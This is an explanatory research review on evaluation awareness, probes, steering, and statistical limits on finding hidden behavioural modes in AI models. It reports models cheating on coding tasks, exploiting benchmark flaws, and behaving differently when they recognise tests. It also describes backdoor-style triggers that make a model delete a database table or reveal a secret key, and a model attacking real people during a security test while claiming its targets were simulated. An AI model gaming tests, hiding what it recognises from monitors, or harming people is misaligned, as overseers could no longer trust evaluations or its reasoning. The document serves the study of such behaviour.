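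Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". To measure it, they ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a piece of information in the model's internal activity. These methods can disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for two of Anthropic's models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

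Asking a model whether it was being tested is also an imperfect method, because the question may be what first suggests the idea. A model that answers correctly may not have recognised the test while it was working.

Some newer models write about tests far more often than earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

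The 2.3% and 96% figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure a trend. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also conclude that it isn't. But when the model considers the question in 96% of runs, few runs without it are left for comparison.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Probes are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain when a model has silently recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it did. They generated about 164,000 documents describing how the X100 series, a fictional family of models, adds the symbol whenever the models believe they are in an evaluation. After training on these documents, the model added § to its answers too, but it also discussed tests and the symbol at length in its reasoning. The researchers then trained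 it further on edited examples that left out this discussion but kept the symbol in the answer.

The discussion largely disappeared, with remarks about the purpose of an evaluation in at most 1.5% of answers in every set of prompts. Up to 20% of answers to tests of knowledge and reasoning still included remarks that the prompt looked like a test question. The table gives the share of answers with the symbol when a system prompt identified the model as an X100. In the middle columns, the prompt also stated whether the conversation was an evaluation. In the last two, the researchers steered the model's internal activity instead.

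| Prompts | No statement | Evaluation | Not an evaluation | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

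The symbol clearly depends on whether the model has information that it is being evaluated, as one sentence in the prompt could reduce its rate on multiple-choice questions from nearly 100% to nearly zero. However, when the prompt stated that the model was in deployment (ordinary use), the rate fell only to 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this statement doesn't rule out an evaluation, because a developer can also evaluate a model that is already in deployment.

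Steering usually had a much weaker effect than the prompt. It made the symbol common on harmful requests but barely reduced how often it appeared on multiple-choice questions. One direction therefore doesn't contain everything that determines whether the model treats a prompt as a test. A tester who steers a model towards ordinary use can't assume that the model no longer recognises the test.

### Recognition or just the format

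The results without any statement suggest that the model mostly recognises the look of a test. It marked almost every multiple-choice question but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, even though safety researchers wrote those as a test too. Across all prompts, the symbol tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where the original model had written about the purpose of an evaluation (−0.09).

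The format of the prompts can also make a probe seem better than it is. In BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make". Donnelly and colleagues measured how well this first word alone predicted the symbol, using the AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer with the symbol than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the first word gave 0.973. One probe, applied shortly before the model began its reasoning, scored 0.931 on BBH but no better than guessing (0.44 to 0.50) on the three other sets of prompts.

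The researchers tried three kinds of method at this point, the best place to read the model's activity: ten probes, 22 versions of a technique that translates internal activity into likely words, and a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

| Method (best version) | Median AUC | WildChat | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Translation into words | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
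| Questions to a trained model | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The medians cover four sets of prompts, including Triggers, on which none of the methods did clearly better than guessing. They also slightly overstate performance, because each is the best of many versions. On users' conversations, two of the methods provided useful information, but not enough to rely on in an individual case.

The experiment may still underestimate what such methods can do, because Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original model and then applied them to the retrained one, whose activity may represent tests differently. The symbol is also an imperfect sign that the model has recognised a test. On one set of agent tasks, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model was told outright that it was being evaluated. A probe that correctly detected recognition there would seem to be wrong. The study also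 covers only one model, so it mainly shows that researchers should not trust a probe for silent recognition until they have checked it on several kinds of prompt.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues summarise earlier studies that reached different conclusions about how often this happens. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of openly available models, with little or no effect on the answers. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models that had learned how evaluations work could score as safer even without mentioning a test.

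The disagreement may arise partly because what a model believes about a test's purpose affects its conduct more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their success rate. Telling them its purpose changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

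Here the tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Measurement errors can therefore go in either direction, and an overseer can't correct for them by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

Models can also behave better when told they are being tested, which is the more familiar pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Because the sentence mentioned behaviour, it also hinted at the task's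 purpose, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's findings. The comparison uses only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other traps in peralice's collection, but it did exploit unintended flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. A model may therefore rarely cheat on obvious traps because it recognises them, not because it has stopped cheating.

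Internal measurements suggest that recognizing a test influences many of the choices that models make in it. Anthropic had an automated investigator examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity in a large set of test conversations. A judge found that in 43% of them, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices changed. The test results would be too optimistic if recognizing the test had made the model more careful, or too pessimistic if it had made the model careless.

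A model can also be dangerously wrong about whether a situation is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often wrote that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning was therefore not a reliable account of what it could work out about the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real.

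### Monitoring the activity itself

People who read only a model's output can miss both its emotional states and its recognition of a test, so some researchers want to monitor its internal activity directly. Anthropic proposes tracking vectors such as "desperate" during training and use, and checking the output more closely when one of them spikes. A single vector could cover many situations, including ones nobody had thought to list as warning signs. But a simple threshold would cause false alarms. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the model merely read a desperate email from someone else.

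Developers could also make the problem worse by training models to express less. Anthropic warns that if a model learns to suppress signs of emotion, the underlying representations may remain. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately tried something similar, using a fairly ordinary training method. It removed most of the model's remarks about tests, but the model kept marking the tests it recognised. A drop in such remarks is therefore reassuring only if another measurement drops too.

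The evidence for internal monitoring is much stronger for emotions than for test recognition. Researchers could predict the effect of steering with emotion vectors from readings they had taken beforehand. The best methods for detecting test recognition worked on some prompts and failed on others, and their readings could reflect a question's format rather than recognition. Both kinds of monitoring require access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as Anthropic don't give to ordinary users.

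Because these states depend on the text, developers can also examine them after an incident. Anyone with the full transcript and the model's weights can rerun the text through the model and measure any direction at any token, including directions nobody knew about at the time. The measurements will match the original values except for small rounding differences.

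## What tests can show about a network with several modes

Investigators can rerun a transcript after an incident, but a tester wants to find a dangerous mode before it causes harm. More tests make a rare mode easier to find, but only if some of them put the network into the state where the mode appears. If none do, the tester has to change the state directly.

### Rare modes and unreachable ones

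Suppose a network enters a bad mode in one run out of 10,000. The probability that 3,000 independent tests all miss the mode is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%, so the tester has only about a 26% chance of seeing it even once. Raising this chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests. If people then use the network a million times a day, the mode will appear about 100 times a day.

A similar calculation shows how low a failure rate testers can infer when no test fails. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a bound ten times the true rate in this example.

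Similar tests provide less information than independent ones. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that asking each question in several paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the same factor applied to the 3,000 tests, they would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to 0.3%.

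Both calculations assume that the tests reach the same states as ordinary use, in the same proportions. The unit described in section one computes AND until both inputs have been on together, and OR from then on. If the tester resets it before every trial, they will never see it compute OR, however many trials they run.

Now suppose that 2% of runs in ordinary use reach an internal state that never occurs in the tests. The tester knows nothing about the failure rate in that state, so it could be 100%. Even if the tests represent the other 98% perfectly, the overall failure rate could be as high as

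0.98 × (3/n) + 0.02 × 1.

The limit is about 2.1% for 3,000 tests and 2.0% for 3 million. Running a thousand times as many tests barely lowers it, but halving the share of untested states nearly halves it. The Mamba-2 models that failed only on long texts are a practical example.

### Single answers and consistent ones

Most benchmarks measure how often a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured consistency. They gave 18 language models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, they calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

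The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on consistency, the stricter measure. Gaps between models could also be much larger on consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency.

If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had the same independent chance of being right, its single-try score of 97.8% would give a consistency of 0.978^16, or about 70%. Its actual consistency was 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions with mixed results. Repeating a question helps a tester find mixed results, but a tester can only find more of the consistent failures by asking new questions.

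These results are weak evidence for hidden modes. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so most failures didn't reflect a general inability to do that kind of task. Each question also began a new conversation, so the failures can't have come from a mode that depends on earlier exchanges. The failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

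However, the amount of reasoning made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort, though at both settings it could answer at least one question in nearly every family. A test at one effort setting can therefore be a poor guide to a model's reliability at another.

### A policy with a hidden variable

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises the gap between tests and ordinary use. A policy π(a | x, r) is the probability that a model takes action a when its input is x and its regime is r, where r is either evaluation or deployment. Tests reveal the policy only for r = evaluation, so two models can behave identically in every test and still behave differently from each other in deployment.

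The regime r is part of the model's surroundings, while the modulatory signal m is inside the network. The regime can affect the network only through cues in its input, such as the format of a prompt or the length of a session, and these cues may change m even if the network doesn't recognise that it is in a test. Hummos and colleagues' ordinary recurrent networks changed their predictions when a block of numbers ran longer than usual, so a regime with longer blocks would have produced different behaviour.

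Let Z be everything the model receives during a run. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about the regime. It is zero if Z has the same distribution in both regimes, and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two regimes are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro derives the limit

|risk in evaluation − risk in deployment| ≤ B√(2·I(Z; R)),

where risk is the average harm from the model's actions and B is the greatest harm that one action can do. The proof starts from the fact that the model learns about the regime only through Z, so its actions can't depend on the regime more strongly than Z does. If Z reveals little, the model must act similarly in both regimes, and the average harm must be similar too.

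Suppose B is 1 and the model receives a single cue that points to the correct regime 60% of the time. The information is about 0.020, and the risks can differ by up to 0.20. The formula guarantees a difference below 0.01 only if the cue is correct no more than about 50.5% of the time. If the cue is always correct, the formula gives a limit of 1.18, which is useless because the difference can't exceed 1. The formula is therefore useful to a tester only when tests are almost indistinguishable from ordinary use. It also gives only a maximum, so a model that recognises every test may still behave the same way outside them.

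This limit is correct only if the same action does equal harm in both regimes. In the appendix, Santos-Grueiro derives a limit twice as large and attributes the difference to a choice of convention, but neither limit is correct without this condition. An agent that deletes files may do no harm in an isolated test and great harm on a company's computers. The risk then differs between the regimes even if the agent can't tell them apart and the information is therefore zero.

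### Training a model to ignore its regime

Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove the information about r from inside the model. In regime-blind training, a probe learns to identify the regime from the model's activity after its last layer. The training then adjusts the model to make the probe less accurate, with a strength set by α, while a separate error signal preserves the model's performance on its task.

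The experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with three kinds of conditional behaviour. A model agreed that the Earth is flat if the user's profile said "Flat Earther", wrote code that deletes a database table if the prompt gave the year as 2026 instead of 2025, or revealed a secret key if the prompt contained a debug label. Santos-Grueiro gradually increased α and checked the behaviour and the probe.

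| Behaviour | Model | Effect on the behaviour | Could the probe still identify the regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | Qwen | Stopped near the highest α | No, well before the behaviour stopped |
| Flat Earth | Llama | Stopped, then returned at higher α | Yes, when the behaviour stopped |
| Deleting a table | Qwen | No effect | Yes |
| Deleting a table | Llama | Stopped, then returned at higher α | Yes, according to the main text |
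| Revealing a key | Qwen | Stopped | No |
| Revealing a key | Llama | Stopped, returned, then stopped again | Yes, though its accuracy fluctuated |

In Llama, the training could suppress a behaviour while the internal signal remained. The flat-Earth experiment shows this. The table-deletion experiment may also show it, but the evidence is uncertain because a figure caption contradicts the main text and puts the probe's accuracy near chance. Better behaviour after such training therefore does not prove that the model has lost the signal. In every Llama experiment, the behaviour returned when α increased further.

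A failed probe doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In Qwen, the probe could no longer identify the regime once α reached about 0.5, but the model kept agreeing that the Earth is flat until α was close to 1. The information may have remained in a form that this probe couldn't read, or in another part of the model. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims only that the training makes conditional behaviour harder to maintain.

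The experiments are also very small. They tested each unwanted behaviour with a single prompt, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so the measured rate could only be 0% or 100%. The training examples that Santos-Grueiro lists for the secret key don't contain the key, so it is unclear how the models learned to reveal it. The method also needs examples labelled by regime, and the experiments used the same cues for training and testing, so they provide no evidence that the method would remove a cue nobody had noticed.

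### Recording, clamping and sweeping the signal

A tester with access to a signal inside the network can use that signal to search for hidden modes. The unit that switches from AND to OR is a convenient example for comparing ways to search.

Recording m during ordinary tests would expose the switch even if the tester reset the unit after every trial. The output for (1, 1) is correct for AND, but m jumps from 1 to 2, so the tester can see that there is a state in which they haven't tried the other inputs. Recording can also continue after release, with an alarm for values of m outside the tested range. But recording m doesn't show what the network would do at those values.

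A tester who clamps m at 2 and tries all four inputs finds the OR table without having to discover which events bring m to that value. However, clamping can put a network into states it would never enter by itself, so a failure under clamping may be a false alarm.

Clamping can also hide unstable behaviour. The sudden chaos in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' network depends on output gates that respond to the network's activity. Holding all these gates half open would turn the network into an ordinary random one with half the feedback, which stays at rest whenever g_h is below 2. A tester who clamped the gates could therefore find the network stable and miss the chaos. If m controls learning, clamping it also can't undo earlier weight changes.

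To sweep the signal, the tester clamps it at a series of values. Seven values of m from 0.5 to 2, in steps of 0.25, reveal all three of the unit's modes, including the one in which it never fires. The tester could still miss a mode that occupies a range narrower than the step.

The direction of a sweep matters if the network has several stable states. The unit in section four has a feedback gain of 1.5 and a constant input u. If u instead falls slowly from 1, the unit switches from its positive state to its negative one at about −0.21. If u rises slowly from −1, the unit switches back at about +0.21. A tester who sweeps in only one direction would find one boundary and could mistake it for a fixed threshold. Sweeping in both directions shows that, between these two values, the response depends on which state the unit was already in.

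Testers can also restart the network from many different states and let it run freely. Unlike clamping, this leaves its feedback loops intact. States saved from ordinary use are especially useful because the network is known to reach them. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used states left over from other texts to repair their Mamba models, and a tester could use such states to look for failures.

Long sessions require no access to the network's internal activity. If the tester gives the AND/OR unit n random inputs without resetting it, the probability of missing the OR behaviour is

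2·(3/4)^n − (1/2)^n.

Ten test inputs reveal it about 89% of the time, and 20 reveal it more than 99% of the time. Both inputs must be on together, and then exactly one must be on. A mode that requires a long or unusual series of events could take far more testing to find, but a tester who can clamp m could put the network in that mode directly.

### How many settings there are

Testing every setting of m is practical only if m contains few signals. Three signals at five levels each give 5³ = 125 settings. Running 3,000 tests at every setting takes 375,000 runs, which may be feasible for a small network. With ten signals, there are almost 10 million settings.

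Testers can save work by covering every pair of levels for any two signals, instead of every combination of levels for all the signals. For three signals with five levels each, this takes 25 settings instead of 125. But if a mode appears only at one particular combination of all three levels, the 25 settings have only a one-in-five chance of including it.

Mixture-of-experts models are far beyond a complete sweep. A layer that chooses 8 of 256 experts has

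256! / (8! × 248!) ≈ 4 × 10^14

possible combinations. At a million combinations per second, testing a single layer once would take about 13 years. Two such layers have about 1.7 × 10^29 joint settings, before counting the different texts that a tester would want to try at each one.

Many of these combinations may never occur, because the router chooses experts according to the text, but the tester can't easily list the ones that will. Switching each expert on or off in turn takes fewer experiments, a few hundred per layer. This could identify an expert that produces harmful answers by itself, but not a harmful effect that requires several experts together.

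A language model doesn't come with a list of its internal directions that testers could count. Researchers could vary the strength of the "desperate" vector in Claude because they had already chosen the emotion and found its direction. Testers can't do this with a direction they haven't found.

### A single index for the network's activity

Since nobody can test every setting of a large model, some researchers try to summarise its activity with measures from neuroscience. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026), Ugail and Howard combined two such measures into one index: how long trends in the activity persist, and how much the coordination between units varies over time.

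Researchers recorded 128 units in GPT-2-medium, a 345-million-parameter model, while it generated 256 tokens, repeating this 15 times in each of five conditions. The index averaged 0.41 when the model answered reasoning prompts, −0.58 when it repeated a phrase, and −0.19 when the researchers made its word choice very random. It averaged 0.17 after they removed most of the attention heads in the top four layers, and 0.19 after they added noise to the weights in those layers.

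Only the difference between reasoning and random word choice remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The values also overlapped between conditions, and Ugail and Howard describe continuous variation instead of jumps between separate states. So an overseer could not use the index to tell which condition a run belonged to, let alone detect an unknown mode.

The index also did not reliably distinguish the intact model from the damaged ones. This may be partly because the researchers recorded activity in earlier layers than those they damaged, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing the text that the model generated and then read back. The text also differed between conditions, so the index may have measured how repetitive or random the writing was.

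The paper also reports a t statistic of 2.48 for reasoning against repetition, but it should be about 8 given the reported averages and standard errors. This index is therefore much weaker evidence about modes than the Lyapunov exponents that Jones measured, which at least show directly whether two nearly identical runs will diverge.

### An instrument for detecting drift

Kaplan's instrument measures a model's behaviour to detect changes in its dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or declining resources that a task doesn't require. A separate language model classifies each of the model's answers.

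Kaplan first asked each model the same questions twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so the measured difference shows how much apparent drift is only noise. The smallest drift the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases, this smallest drift was about 3 percentage points when a model nearly always gave the desired answer and between 6.5 and 11 points when the answers varied more.

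Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Measuring rare behaviour requires especially large samples. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

Kaplan then fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The first two rows of the table show the percentage-point change in how often each version declined resources or influence it didn't need, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last row shows the shift in a measure of power-seeking taken from the model's internal activity, as a share of the shift in the version trained only on harmful advice.

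| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

Anyone who tested the version trained on 75% harmful answers only with reasoning on would have missed one of its modes. With reasoning on, the results ruled out a drift of more than about 3 points, apart from possible differences between servers. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a drift of 30 points. Two later experiments without reasoning gave 21 and 23 points, so the exact size is less certain, but all three results are far larger than the drift with reasoning on.

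Kaplan also varied the amount of reasoning. The drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of it, even though that limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. A test that started at 256 tokens would have missed most of the drift. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, the drift was about 15 points. This suggests that having any text before the answer may account for part of the reduction, though the evidence for this is weaker.

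One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training influence the answer. Kaplan proposes fine-tuning the model on examples that include reasoning, to see whether the drift then appears in both settings.

The internal reading revealed the drift that the model's answers did not show, but it would also have caused false alarms. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice, yet the model's behaviour didn't become less aligned on the self-interest questions. To interpret such a reading, an overseer would need to compare it with the reading after similar but harmless training.

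In another experiment, Kaplan placed 100 exchanges containing harmful medical advice before each question, as though the unmodified model had given that advice itself. For a language model, this is equivalent to starting from a different state. The model's answers about self-interest changed by less than one percentage point, and the results ruled out a change of more than 2.5 points. But Kaplan ran this experiment only with reasoning on, the setting that had concealed the drift in the fine-tuned models.

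### Whether modulation is special

Qwen3.5-9B has no separate modulator network, yet it developed a tendency that appeared in one setting and almost disappeared in another. This supports a serious objection to blaming modulation for hidden modes, since ordinary training can also tie a behaviour to a context.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to train Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Tests that resemble the training can make such a change seem general even though the old behaviour persists in other contexts.

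The mathematics also supports the objection, because hidden modes don't require a separate modulator. If m depends only on the current input, a large enough network without a modulator can approximate the same behaviour. If m depends on the past, an ordinary recurrent network can store that past in its own activity. Costacurta and colleagues' proof about LSTMs is an example.

Adding a modulator does not always create dangerous modes. The response of Tsuda and colleagues' networks changed fairly smoothly between the trained settings, and the proof for Mamba shows that there is a limit to how far its gates can drive the state. How a modulator affects testing depends on what it controls, whether it has a memory, and how the rest of the network responds.

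The text a model produces while reasoning changes how it answers, but that is not enough reason to call the text a modulatory signal, because almost every intermediate step in a network changes a later one. If all of these steps counted as modulation, the claim that modulation creates hidden modes would be true of nearly any network and would no longer help a tester decide where to look.

A modulator can give a small part of a system control over a large part, so a small change can have wide effects. For example, Costacurta and colleagues taught their system a new task by retraining only its modulator. Ordinary networks can also learn new behaviour from small changes, but they did so less consistently in that experiment.

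The same concentration of control can help the tester. A tester can vary a separate signal, such as Hummos and colleagues' Z, across its range, but an ordinary recurrent network has no equivalent signal. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A signal that people can find and control becomes more valuable as less of a model's work appears in its text.

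Existing comparisons between modulated and ordinary networks mostly measure accuracy, so they can't show whether modulation makes hidden modes more common. A better experiment would train both kinds of network to the same score on the same tasks, then search each equally hard for behaviour that the original tests missed. It would also have to measure how much effort it takes to find each mode, because a modulated network could have more hidden modes and still be easier to test.
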